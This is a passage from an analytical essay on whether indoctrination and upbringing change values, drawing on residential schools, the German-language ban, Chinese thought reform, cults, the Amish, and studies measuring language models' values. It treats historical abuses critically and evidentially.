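Political lessons may even have made people less productive. In the mid-1950s Poland removed indoctrination from its schools and left the rest of the curriculum alone. In *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school*, Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska (2024) compared children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off dates, who had received different amounts of indoctrination. They studied the children's later education and employment, and in the working-paper version they report lasting benefits for those who had received less.

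In a Finnish experiment from the 1970s, by contrast, indoctrination may have worked. Some schoolchildren took a course that presented capitalism as oppression and the Soviet Union as a moral example. According to FEE, an American group that campaigns for free markets, researchers traced 221 of these pupils and found that they earned roughly 10% less as adults than pupils who had followed the normal course. They were no less educated or intelligent, but they had more often chosen artistic careers or public sector jobs. FEE presents this as harm done by indoctrination, but the children could equally have learned to care less about money and lived accordingly, an outcome the Soviet state wanted but did not get. The evidence is weak because it comes from so few pupils in one local experiment. If the effect is real, circumstances may help explain the difference, since a Finn could live comfortably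 on 10% less pay, while a Soviet farmer who neglected her plot would have gone hungry.

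## Forced assimilation of minority and indigenous children

Soviet and Chinese pupils mostly went home after lessons, to parents who could contradict their teachers. From the nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, the governments of the United States and Canada took that chance away from many Indigenous parents by sending their children to boarding schools, often far from home. The schools were meant to raise the children to speak English and live like white Christians.

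### Schools that separated children from their families

Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania in 1879, wanted to "kill the Indian" in each pupil and "save the man." According to *The Social and Cultural Impact of the Boarding School Era*, American officials believed that children who learned only English would see English as superior and abandon their own languages. They expected children who lost their own culture to become loyal to American culture.

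Canada modelled its residential schools on the American ones. *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, 2015) calls the policy behind them "cultural genocide" because it aimed to make Aboriginal peoples cease to exist as distinct peoples. About 150,000 children attended 139 schools, most of them run by Catholic or Anglican missionaries with government money. From 1920 the law required Indigenous children aged 7 to 15 to attend whatever school an official chose. Truancy officers could take children by force, and parents who resisted risked fines or prison. Pupils could go home for the summer, but many didn't see their families for years.

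Canadian schools generally allowed pupils to speak only English. Staff punished some children for speaking their own languages by beating them badly enough to scar them for life, and others by pushing needles into their tongues. Some principals and teachers ignored the rules on language and on visits from parents. For decades pupils spent half of each day on lessons and religion and the other half on supposed trade training, which was mostly manual labour by 1910.

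In the United States, the Department of the Interior has identified 417 federal schools in 37 states or territories and 1,025 other institutions with similar aims (NICWA's *Department of Interior Releases Federal Indian Boarding School Investigative Report Vol. II*, 2024). Its first report, in 2022, counted more than 500 deaths of children. Its second, in 2024, documented 973 between 1819 and 1969. By then the department had reviewed about 103 million pages of records, but it says the true number is higher, according to Anchorage Daily News' *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools* (2024). For Canada, APTN News' *NCTR announces 400 names added to missing registrar at NDTR ceremony* gives an estimate of 6,000 deaths, which experts think could be much too low.

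### Testimony and records

More than 6,000 people gave testimony to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. In the United States, Newland (2024), in *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Report Volume 2*, recalls meeting hundreds of people who described their own or their relatives' experiences, many for the first time. Testimony is the best evidence of things that staff had good reason not to write down. When former pupils of different schools describe the same punishments, they are unlikely to have invented them. Only former pupils can say whether they believed what the schools taught or merely went along with it.

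Survivors' testimony can't establish the average effect of the schools. No survivor can know how she would have lived if she had stayed at home, and the children who died left no testimony. Survivors who come forward may also have had worse experiences than those who don't, or they may find it less painful to talk.

Most of the written records come from the governments and churches that ran the system. Between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, Canadian officials classed 40% to 75% of residential school pupils as neglected. Many of these children may have been well cared for by families whose customs the officials misunderstood, so the figures are better evidence of why officials took children than of how parents treated them. Other records are missing or closed to researchers. Canada's National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation reports in *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025) that in September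 2025 it verified the names of another 1,143 children who had died because of the schools, so a child's absence from its register is not evidence that the child survived.

### Effects on the pupils' adult lives

The economist Donna Feir made the first serious attempt to estimate the average effect. In a 1991 survey of Indigenous people in western Canada, former residential pupils were less likely than others to have a job, but more likely to take part in traditional activities. They were also almost ten years older on average, and officials had tended to choose children from more traditional homes, so these differences alone don't show that the schools ruined their pupils' prospects or preserved their culture.

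Feir (2016), in *The long-term effects of forcible assimilation policy*, gets round this problem by using a dispute between the government and the Catholic Church. The government began closing the schools after 1945, and their share of Indigenous enrolment fell from over half to under a fifth in twenty years. The Church resisted, but it had less reason to resist where it already had many other churches and schools. Attendance fell faster in districts where more of the non-Indigenous population had been Catholic in 1941. Feir could compare how people's adult lives changed from one birth cohort to the next in communities where attendance fell at different speeds. The method would give wrong answers if something else, such as discrimination by employers, had also changed faster in the more Catholic districts.

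| Outcome in 1991 | Former pupils | Others | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 48% | 49% | +18 points |
| Had a job | 39% | 49% | +15 points |
| Received government transfers | 37% | 27% | −21 points |
| Lived in an Aboriginal community | 56% | 35% | −25 points |
| Took part in traditional activities | 15% | 7% | −13 points |

These figures come from Feir's 2013 working paper. Except for high school, where the raw figures hardly differ, every estimated effect is in the opposite direction from the simple comparison. About 20% of former pupils spoke an Aboriginal language at home, and Feir estimates that about 28% would have if they had not attended. The estimates for community life and traditional activities are the least certain. A second method, based on when nearby schools opened and closed, gave estimates of 11 and 9 points, and either could be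 due to chance.

The economic gains don't show that children had to leave their families to get an education, because the alternative was often an underfunded day school or no high school within reach. The survey also left out prisoners, homeless people and everyone who had died by 1991. At the most abusive schools, judging by later compensation claims, the gain in employment disappeared, although that finding depends on only about 70 people.

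Feir also compared people under 49 who had lived away from home while at school. Those who had been in residential schools were 18 percentage points more likely to speak an Aboriginal language at home than those who had lived elsewhere, mostly with non-Indigenous families. The residential schools punished children for speaking their languages but housed them with other children who knew those languages. Feir concludes that cultures depend on contact with people who know them, and that losing this contact does more damage than force. However, some people had answered only that they lived "somewhere else", which Feir took to mean a foster or boarding home, and the former residential pupils were slightly less likely than the others to take part in traditional activities.

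### The children of former pupils

A language is unusually easy to destroy in this way. In the transmission equation, *b* (the share of children who acquire something their parents lack) can be high for a value such as generosity, because children meet generous people everywhere. For a small language, *b* is close to zero once the neighbours have also stopped speaking it. The long-run share of speakers is then also close to zero, unless nearly every remaining speaker passes the language on. A government can therefore destroy the language by keeping one or two generations of children away from people who speak it, without persuading anyone that the language is inferior.

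The evidence on other harm to later generations is mixed. Feir (2015), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education*, found that the children of mothers who had attended residential schools were healthier but did worse in education than they would otherwise have done. Parents' attitudes to schooling are a likely reason for the worse education results. A woman who was taken from her family to attend school may not encourage her children to trust teachers, even if her own diploma helped her find work. The second generation may therefore have lost some of the first generation's gain in education.

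The findings on former pupils' own health also seem to conflict. *Indian residential schools* (Feir and Auld, 2021) found that attending the schools in Canada increased adult height and made a healthy weight more likely, mainly after the 1950s. Giving Compass describes research on more than 700 former pupils in the United States that linked their treatment at school to poorer health as adults. Both findings may be right, since regular meals can help children grow taller even if the school harms them in other ways. The Native American Rights Fund's *Trigger Points* (2019), a review of research, reports that the schools can also affect people who never attended one, and that some people draw strength from their relatives' survival.

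### The ban on German in American schools

German immigrants and their children made up more than 10% of the American population in 1900. Other Americans mostly regarded them as patriotic and quick to assimilate, although many of their children attended church schools that taught in German. This opinion changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. In 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools, including private and church schools. The Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1923.

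The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka measures how the ban affected children by comparing Ohio and Indiana with Michigan and Kentucky, which passed no such law (*Backlash*, 2020). In the 2016 working-paper version, she takes the American-born sons of German parents who lived in counties along those states' borders in 1920 and traces 14,593 of them to later censuses. Some had been young enough for the ban to affect their schooling, while others had already left school. As in the study of Chinese textbooks, she compares the gap between the two age groups in the states that passed the ban with the same gap in the states that didn't.

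The ban seems to have made the boys more German. As adults, they gave their children more distinctively German names, with an average shift about as large as choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. They were also 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group. Fouka also used army records from 1940 to 1942, when the United States was preparing for war with Germany or already fighting it, and found that they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have volunteered. The average for their age group was 13%.

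The evidence on marriage is the weakest. The effect appears only after Fouka accounts for the number of possible German partners, and a stricter test for chance didn't confirm it. The results on children's names and volunteering are harder to dismiss. Children's names hardly differed in this way among men too old to have been affected by the ban, and the sons of Italian immigrants were no less likely to volunteer in states with a ban.

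Parents may have responded by putting more effort into teaching German culture at home. The effect on names was larger in counties with fewer Germans, as Bisin and Verdier's model predicts, and also in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches cared most about keeping the language. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) presents figures on Sunday schools and German-language church services as further evidence that families and churches made up for the missing lessons.

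Extra teaching can't be the whole explanation, though. Men with a German father and a non-German mother did not choose more German names after the ban, yet their volunteering fell by up to 9.5 points. Resentment could account for this, since a boy could notice that the state had outlawed his father's language without being taught at home. The ban may also have removed a point of contact between the two cultures, because school officials had introduced German lessons in public schools partly to attract children away from the church schools.

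German immigrants had reacted quite differently to hostility during the war itself. Fouka (2019), in *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination*, found that they gave themselves and their children more American names and applied for citizenship in greater numbers, especially in the most hostile states. Some may have become more attached to America, but these steps may also have been outward compliance, a sensible precaution for people whose neighbours suspected them of spying. The sons who chose their children's names years later were under much less pressure.

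Bans on minority languages don't always provoke a backlash. A study of English-only school laws across the United States, summarised by SIOE, found that the laws had very little effect on immigrant children in general, including on whether they served in the Second World War. The effect was larger in Ohio and Indiana, possibly because those states singled out one group's language. Nineteenth-century France used schools to make its population more alike. Fouka suggests that such policies work better when the goal is attainable, the majority's identity brings large rewards and the state enforces the rules strictly.

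### Removing a culture and winning loyalty

Whether the residential schools failed depends on which of their aims is being judged. The Chiefs of Ontario's *Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (2015) calls Canada's attempt to wipe out Aboriginal cultures a failure, and the cultures did survive. The economist Randall Akee, writing for ICT, concluded from Feir's results that the schools had achieved their goal of assimilation. Feir's figures support Akee on language, work and where people lived. But the survey measured what people did, so it can't show whether former pupils preferred the values of the society that had taken them from their parents.

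Forced assimilation can remove languages, ceremonies and skills from a culture without anyone's agreement, at least when each generation has to learn them from the last. Getting people to value something else is a separate task, because it requires them to internalise what they are taught. East Germany likewise had more success weakening religion than teaching generosity to strangers.

The ban on German shows the difference most clearly, because one law had both effects. Most church schools never went back to teaching in German after the Supreme Court struck the ban down. Yet boys whose schools had stopped teaching in German were less willing to volunteer for the US Army. An identity needs much less teaching than a language does. Most Irish people, for example, had stopped speaking Irish long before most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

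The German children still went home every day, while residential pupils might not see their parents for most of the year. That is probably why the German families could compensate when the residential pupils' families so often couldn't. But even the residential schools' greater control over children did not reliably produce loyalty. Some historians argue that these schools trained an educated elite who spent their careers fighting for Indigenous rights. Phil Fontaine attended two residential schools in Manitoba, spoke publicly in 1990 about the abuse he had suffered, and later helped negotiate compensation for survivors as National Chief of the Assembly of First Nations.

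Other former pupils did serve the country that had tried to erase their culture. Many of the Navajo code talkers, who sent secret messages for the US Marines in the Second World War, had attended boarding schools that punished them for speaking Navajo. Their service is hard to credit to the schools' programme, since the military needed them for their Navajo.

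## Prison re-education and cults

The boarding schools had years to change children's values. In the early 1950s the Chinese Communists tried to change the convictions of adults, including Western missionaries, doctors and students they had arrested as spies. Their prisons controlled what these Westerners ate, when they slept and whom they spoke to. China later deported most of them, so researchers could see how much of a new conviction lasted once that control ended.

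### Inside thought reform

The Chinese called their programme thought reform and used it in universities and offices as well as prisons. Americans called it "brainwashing", after a journalist's translation of a Chinese colloquialism. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Lifton (1961) describes his interviews in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with 25 Westerners just released from prison and 15 Chinese intellectuals.

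Robert Jay Lifton divides the Chinese prison programme into twelve steps, beginning with an attack on the prisoner's sense of who he was. Interrogators told one prisoner, a doctor, that he was a spy and treated his denials as insincerity. They chained prisoners and kept them awake, and cellmates further along in their own reform joined in the accusations. Prisoners also had to denounce their friends and colleagues, and each betrayal made it harder to turn back. Some began to hallucinate or thought about killing themselves.

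Then the officials became kind. One priest went before the judge on Christmas Day and found a sunlit room, cigarettes and tea. The judge told him that his treatment had been too harsh and that a really good confession would close his case.

Prisoners often made up wild crimes in their first confessions. When officials rejected these, the prisoners turned to real events and learned to describe them from "the people's standpoint", so that a casual remark about approaching Communist armies became espionage. Group study and mutual criticism continued for the rest of their imprisonment. Instructors looked for ways a prisoner had failed to meet his own standards. One instructor asked a priest whether he believed in serving others, and the priest replied that it was his creed. The instructor then asked who had made the priest's bed at the mission, and the priest admitted that a servant had.

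This instructor used a value the priest already held to make him ashamed of his life in China, so he had no need to teach him a new one. Communism then supplied an explanation for the shame and a way out of it. As prisoners made progress, their cellmates accepted them and their conditions improved. By the end, one European missionary was helping to extract a confession from a Chinese priest.

*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) divides prison re-education into three stages. "Unfreezing" exhausts the prisoner and cuts him off from anyone who supports his old beliefs, which makes him want to change. "Changing" gives him a new way of seeing himself, which he often picks up from his cellmates. In "refreezing", the new beliefs become part of his personality, and people he cares about approve of them. If this account of refreezing is right, a prisoner will find it hard to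 keep his new beliefs after he goes home to people who reject them.

### After release

Some of the Westerners told reporters in Hong Kong that they had been spies, that they had deserved prison and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. Schein and colleagues knew of no evidence that any of them had been spies. A French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent, just released after three and a half years in prison, asked Lifton whether he was on the people's side or the imperialists'. Lifton classed 15 of the 25 Westerners he interviewed as obviously confused when he first met them.

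Three or four years later, Lifton counted only one of the 25, a Jesuit, as a lasting convert. Most of the others were more hostile to communism than they had been before their arrest. The sample is too small to give a precise success rate, but it probably doesn't leave out many converts, because the timing of a Westerner's release depended more on international politics than on his progress in reform. The Chinese interviews can't show how many of those who stayed in China came to believe what they had confessed, because all 15 people interviewed had chosen to live as refugees in Hong Kong.

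Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 Americans, chosen because thought reform had either clearly influenced them or clearly failed. The few who had changed most now cared more about poor people and thought less of ambition and money. They felt guilty about small indulgences, such as buying some prints or thinking about buying a house. One former prisoner recalled that in 1948 he stepped out of a friend's gate, found a man who had starved to death on the doorstep, and was mainly annoyed that it spoiled his day. In prison, he came to see that annoyance as proof of his selfishness.

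This is roughly the change in value priorities that the Soviet state wanted from its citizens, and it was still visible several years after release. Yet none of these Americans had transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. They may also have been unusually easy to influence. Schein and colleagues suggest that people already prone to guilt about their privileges were the most vulnerable, while seeing a single act of Communist brutality before arrest could make a person almost immune. They offer these ideas as hypotheses because they had so few cases.

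### Prisoners of the Korean War

Captured soldiers in Korea went through a weaker version of the programme. About 4,400 American prisoners came home, and 21, or roughly one in 200, refused to. Not all of the 21 were converts. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, later said he went to China for an education and a life without segregation. Others had informed on fellow prisoners and feared a court martial. Most of the 21 eventually left China.

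Twenty-one American prisoners refused repatriation after the Korean War, but far more had collaborated in the camps, for example by making propaganda broadcasts. Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, concluded that the Chinese had changed few minds but had been very good at controlling behaviour. They broke up the prisoners' social groups, and most of the collaboration that followed involved no change of ideology.

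About two-thirds of the roughly 21,000 Chinese soldiers held in United Nations camps during the Korean War refused to go back to China. Many had served in the Nationalist armies before the Communists conscripted them. Anti-Communist prisoners ran some of the compounds and beat men who wanted to go home, or tattooed them with slogans. A prisoner's choice of country is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

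### Xinjiang

In 2017 China began mass detentions of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in what it calls vocational training centres. Outside estimates put the number detained at a million or more. Detainees studied Mandarin, Chinese law and loyalty to the Communist Party, and had to renounce religious "extremism", which could include wearing a veil or a long beard. Under a 2017 manual that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, staff were to score detainees on their ideological transformation, studies and discipline. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

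Officials announced in 2019 that all the trainees in Xinjiang's centres had graduated, but nobody outside the government can currently measure how many changed their beliefs. A detainee who had only learned what to say would have scored as well as one who had come to believe it. The police continued to watch people after they left the centres and could detain them again, so anyone who still held the forbidden beliefs had good reason to hide them from interviewers. Former detainees can speak more freely abroad, but they are a small and unusual group, like Lifton's Chinese refugees, and some still have relatives in Xinjiang whom the authorities could punish.

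### A weekend with the Moonies

In the 1970s many Western parents came to believe that cults, which sociologists usually call new religious movements, had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap these sons and daughters and lock them up until they gave up their faith. Deprogrammers often targeted members of the Unification Church, led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. His followers believed he was the Messiah, and they agreed to marry strangers at his direction.

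The sociologist Eileen Barker studied how people joined the Unification Church. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), she recalls following more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Her 1984 book, *The Making of a Moonie*, reports what happened to them. The table uses the rounded percentages from a review of the book in The Spectator (1984), although other summaries give a figure nearer 8% for those who joined for more than a week.

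| Stage | Out of every 1,000 guests |
|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | about 100 |
| Were full-time members two years later | about 40 |

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in a study of 104 potential recruits in the United States. The workshops did not overpower everyone who attended, since nine in ten guests did not join. Most of those who joined left within two years, without a deprogrammer's help. Barker adds that deprogramming often failed, and that many of its targets returned to the movement more fanatical than before.

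The funnel also shows how a selection effect can look like persuasion. The 40 had agreed to come, then to join, and had stayed while most other recruits left. A journalist who visited a Unification centre in 1981 would have met them but not the other 960, and might have concluded that the workshops produced devotion. In her book, Barker also compared joiners with other guests and with young people who had never attended. The guests who seemed most suggestible tended either not to join or to leave quickly, the opposite of what we would expect if the church had succeeded by overpowering weak minds.

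But selection can't be the whole explanation, because hardly any of the 40 would have spent those two years in the Unification Church if nobody had invited them to a workshop. Critics of Barker's conclusion point out that 4% is a high conversion rate for a weekend, given that converts took up a new full-time life. The workshop may have strongly affected people with a certain temperament at a certain moment in their lives, and had very little effect on anyone else. Separating its effect from their inclinations would have required inviting a random half of a group of willing guests and comparing them with the other half.

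Deception also weakens the claim that members selected themselves, because a person who accepts an invitation to a friendly rural discussion group has not chosen to investigate a religion. In California, recruiters sometimes hid the church's name until guests had spent days or weeks among its members. The state's supreme court ruled in 1988 that two former members could sue for fraud on these grounds.

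Other critics think coercive influence begins after people join. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing is mainly a way to keep members, by making it too painful to leave. After ten years, a member may have no savings, no career and no friends outside the group, and she may believe that leaving would damn her. The rapid turnover that Barker found is evidence against strong coercion in the first two years, when most people still have a former life to return to. It is much weaker evidence about members who have stayed for decades.

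### What happened when the prophecy failed

A famous study seemed to show that committed believers keep a belief even after events disprove it. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from aliens, announced that a flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the believers had shown little interest in recruiting before the date. When neither saucers nor flood arrived, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the believers began to seek publicity. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. They argued that winning converts helped believers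 reassure themselves that they had been right.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed research notes to show that much of this is wrong. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine had printed two of his letters. *When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book makes little of it. On 18 December, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as a good example of the group's recruiting.

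The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to be observing. Martin had told Riecken, one of the psychologists, that he was a favourite son of God, and he played along. After the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the world's reprieve only after that. The message is the most quoted evidence of faith surviving disproof, and it was partly a response to Riecken's pretended loss of faith.

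The group soon dissolved, and Kelly concludes that its members quickly abandoned the prophecy, which is probably right. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to physically pick her up, and the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy. But people who feel foolish may deny having believed something, so her remark is weak evidence of what she thought at the time. Kelly accepts that belief lasted for some days after the failure and found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Martin kept reporting messages from aliens for much of her life and attracted new followers. She seems to have dropped the one belief that events had disproved but kept the wider outlook that had led her to it.

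Other groups also behaved differently from the believers in the book. Researchers followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s, and later a Baha'i group, through failed predictions of catastrophe and found no burst of recruiting in either. The Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Many laboratory experiments have since tested cognitive dissonance, so the theory doesn't depend on Martin's followers. But their story is no longer good evidence that a close group can keep its members' beliefs from changing when the facts contradict them.

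### Children born into strict groups

The children of converts are a better test of what upbringing in a closed community can do because, unlike their parents, they did not choose the group.

| Group | What is known about children who grew up in it |
|---|---|
| Amish | About 85% stay, and more in some of the strictest branches |
| Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States | 34% still identified as Witnesses in a 2014 Pew survey |
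| Unification Church | A large majority of the first generation of children left |
| Children of God | Most have left, but there is no reliable rate |
| Shakers | Members had no children, and few of the children they took in stayed for life |

The figure for the Unification Church comes from Barker's later research. The estimates come from different methods, and Pew counted people who identified with a religion even if they no longer practised it. But the gap between the Amish and the Witnesses is too large for method alone to explain. The threat of losing one's family doesn't explain it either, because both groups shun baptised members who leave. The Amish don't formally shun young people who leave before baptism, usually at about 20.

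The two groups differ much more in daily life. Most Witness children go to ordinary schools and later work with outsiders. Amish children grow up speaking a dialect of German, usually finish school at about 14 and work among other Amish people. Because Amish children meet few people who live differently, their upbringing should lower *a*, the share of children in the transmission equation who drop their parents' values.

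Isolation alone does not keep children in a group, though. The Children of God, which began in California in 1968, kept many children in communes, taught them there and moved them from country to country. Many later described sexual abuse, which the founder's writings had encouraged. They had good reasons to leave and little to lose, whereas an Amish 20-year-old who stays can usually expect a trade, a spouse and neighbours who will help rebuild a burned barn.

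Barker's *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* describes how new movements tend to loosen their boundaries with the outside world when a second generation arrives. This may keep some children who would otherwise have left, but it also gives them more contact with other ways to live.

A group's size depends on how many children its members have and how many of those children stay. If an Amish couple has six children and 85% stay, about five members replace two, so at that rate the group more than doubles each generation without converting anybody. If a couple in another group has two children and 34% stay, fewer than one member replaces two, and that group shrinks by about two-thirds each generation unless it finds recruits. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, almost entirely through their own children.

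The Shakers required celibacy, so every new member had to come from outside. Some were orphans or children whose parents couldn't support them. The Shakers raised these children until they were old enough to choose whether to stay, and most left. The Shakers had several thousand members at their peak in the nineteenth century and now have two or three, in Maine. A Shaker upbringing conflicted with the desire for sex and a family, which emerged again in each generation, as it did in the kibbutzim.

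### Do strict rules hold a group together?

In 2003 the anthropologist Richard Sosis and his colleague Eric Bressler tested whether communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members. They studied 83 American communes of the nineteenth century, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted each one's demands, such as giving up meat, alcohol, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference.

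Sosis and Bressler were testing the theory that sacrifices work as signals. Someone who will give up coffee, jewellery and her savings probably hasn't joined just for the material benefits, so other members can trust her and cooperate more easily. On this account, the rules can work without changing anyone's values, because they keep out people who were never committed and drive away those whose commitment fades. Causation may also run partly the other way, since a commune that has survived for fifty years has had more time to add rules. The difference between religious and secular communes suggests that sacrifice helps only when members see a meaning in it, and a believer may see a religious meaning in a ban on coffee that a socialist does not.

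### How the Amish keep their children

The Amish are the best evidence that demanding values can last. They began as a separate group in 1693, and their children still adopt plain clothes, modesty, mutual aid and refusal to fight. No state campaign for selflessness has lasted nearly as long. Young Amish people also see more of other ways of life than Soviet citizens did, because they live among Americans with cars and televisions. Many try some of these things in their late teens before they decide whether to be baptized.

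Three centuries of departures may have made this easier. If the people who leave in each generation are those least suited to Amish life, and if temperament is partly heritable, the children of those who stay will on average be slightly better suited to it than their grandparents' generation was. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. If it exists, parents' success in teaching their values reflects selection as well as upbringing, because the children who might have resisted most were born to people who left.

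The Amish also never face the test that Lifton's prisoners faced when China deported them. The prisoners went from total control to none in a day, and lost everyone who had shared their new beliefs. An Amish woman who accepts baptism goes on living among the people who taught her. Her neighbours notice if she buys a smartphone, and they bring food when she is ill. Her ordinary life therefore can't show whether she would keep her lifelong modesty anywhere or only in their company.

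People who leave the Amish provide some evidence. Many give up the buggy and plain clothes but join a Mennonite or evangelical church, and so keep much of the faith they grew up with. Living without a car is hard where everyone else drives, but a former Amish woman in Ohio can find a nearby church whose members share most of her beliefs.

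## Experiments on what language models take from pretraining

Researchers can train several copies of a language model from scratch on text that differs in one respect, give them all the same later training, and see which differences last. They can't do this with people, because nobody can raise the same Amish child once among her own people and once among strangers. Such experiments on models are recent and expensive. Most studies of models' values use a cheaper method, which is to give finished chatbots the questionnaires that psychologists give to people.

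### Whose answers do models give?

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its answers tended to resemble GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations. The researchers also gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two belong together. Western respondents tend to pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because people use shampoo on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands,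 Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people from rich Western countries wrote much of the training text. However, OpenAI had also used human ratings to adjust GPT's answers, and tests of a finished model can't separate the two influences.

Newer models don't clearly resemble any country. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results on the same scale as survey answers from about 95,000 people. Most of the leading models clustered tightly near one edge of the human range. The people nearest to them, about a tenth of the survey sample, scored unusually high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

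The researchers go further and put the models outside the human range, because most of them are further from every country than any two countries are from each other. Many individual people would fail this test too, since the average distance between two people is 0.527 on the researchers' scale, while the largest distance between two countries is 0.484. The leading closed-source models are on average 0.98 from the human mean, which is far, but Claude Opus 4.6 is at 0.61, which is not extreme for a person. About half of the 21 models described in detail also gave less varied answers than the people of any nation, but one person who answered the same questions thousands of times would probably vary less than a nation too.

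The language of a question may affect a model's cultural tendencies less than one might expect. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reported that GPT put more weight on ties to others and on context when it answered in Chinese than when it answered in English. It found similar differences in ERNIE, a Chinese model. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) then tested eight models with many more questions and found almost no overall effect of the language or of the model's country of origin, though GPT still showed a difference in two of the experiments. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They also made the models justify each answer, which could have changed the answers.

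Politics may be an exception. According to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a model's political leaning often differed when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. None of these comparisons tests what a model trained only on Chinese text would be like, because each model learns from many languages.

### What a questionnaire can't show

A model's description of its own values is weaker evidence than a person's description of theirs. The model's training text very probably includes Schwartz's questionnaire and many discussions of it, and post-training rewards answers that people like to hear. The scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave the questionnaire to ten models with five versions of the instructions, and the scores typically varied by about 9%.

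Surveys of the same models also give different results. Huang and colleagues found that models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and stimulation low. Zhang and colleagues list stimulation as the most prominent value of most leading models, including GPT-4o, which both teams tested. They also list power as the second most prominent value of the average human, although it comes last in Schwartz's own surveys. Zhang and colleagues had to convert answers to a different survey into Schwartz's ten values, and the conversion may have introduced errors.

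Huang and colleagues compared the models' questionnaire answers with their choices in 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each option in a question stands for a different value. In one question, a mother complains that her son's father didn't consult her about his plan to take the boy to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle. She could insist on her right to be consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions. Across the ten values, the correlation between the models' stated priorities and their choices was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 American participants.

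The researchers call this a gap between knowing and acting. But the dilemmas may not measure values very well either. Most people would advise the mother to arrange a talk, whatever they think of tradition, because it is the most sensible of the four options. That could explain why the five American and five Chinese models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The human average also correlated with the models' average at 0.99. Individual people differed far more, but each answered only about 107 questions, so chance affected their results much more.

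The study is better evidence about models' knowledge of values. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked which action expressed it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Two human experts, tested on a small sample of the questions, scored 91.3%. This strongly supports the weak form of the pretraining claim, that models can represent human values. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value, which the researchers interpreted as reluctance to act on that value. The lower score might equally reflect realism, since a person who values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option.

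### Love and freedom

Experiments that follow a leaning through training avoid some of these problems. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favour agency, while those built on Gemma favour communion. They had each reward model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", rather than asking the models to describe themselves. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". A Llama-based model, which the same developer had trained on the same human preferences, gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". Across the ten models tested, the Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words among its top ten answers, while the Llama group averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

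Those ten models came from various developers, so their later training could explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. In one pair, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In other runs, they varied the number of human preferences (records of which of two answers a person liked better), and about 100,000 were enough to close most of the gap.

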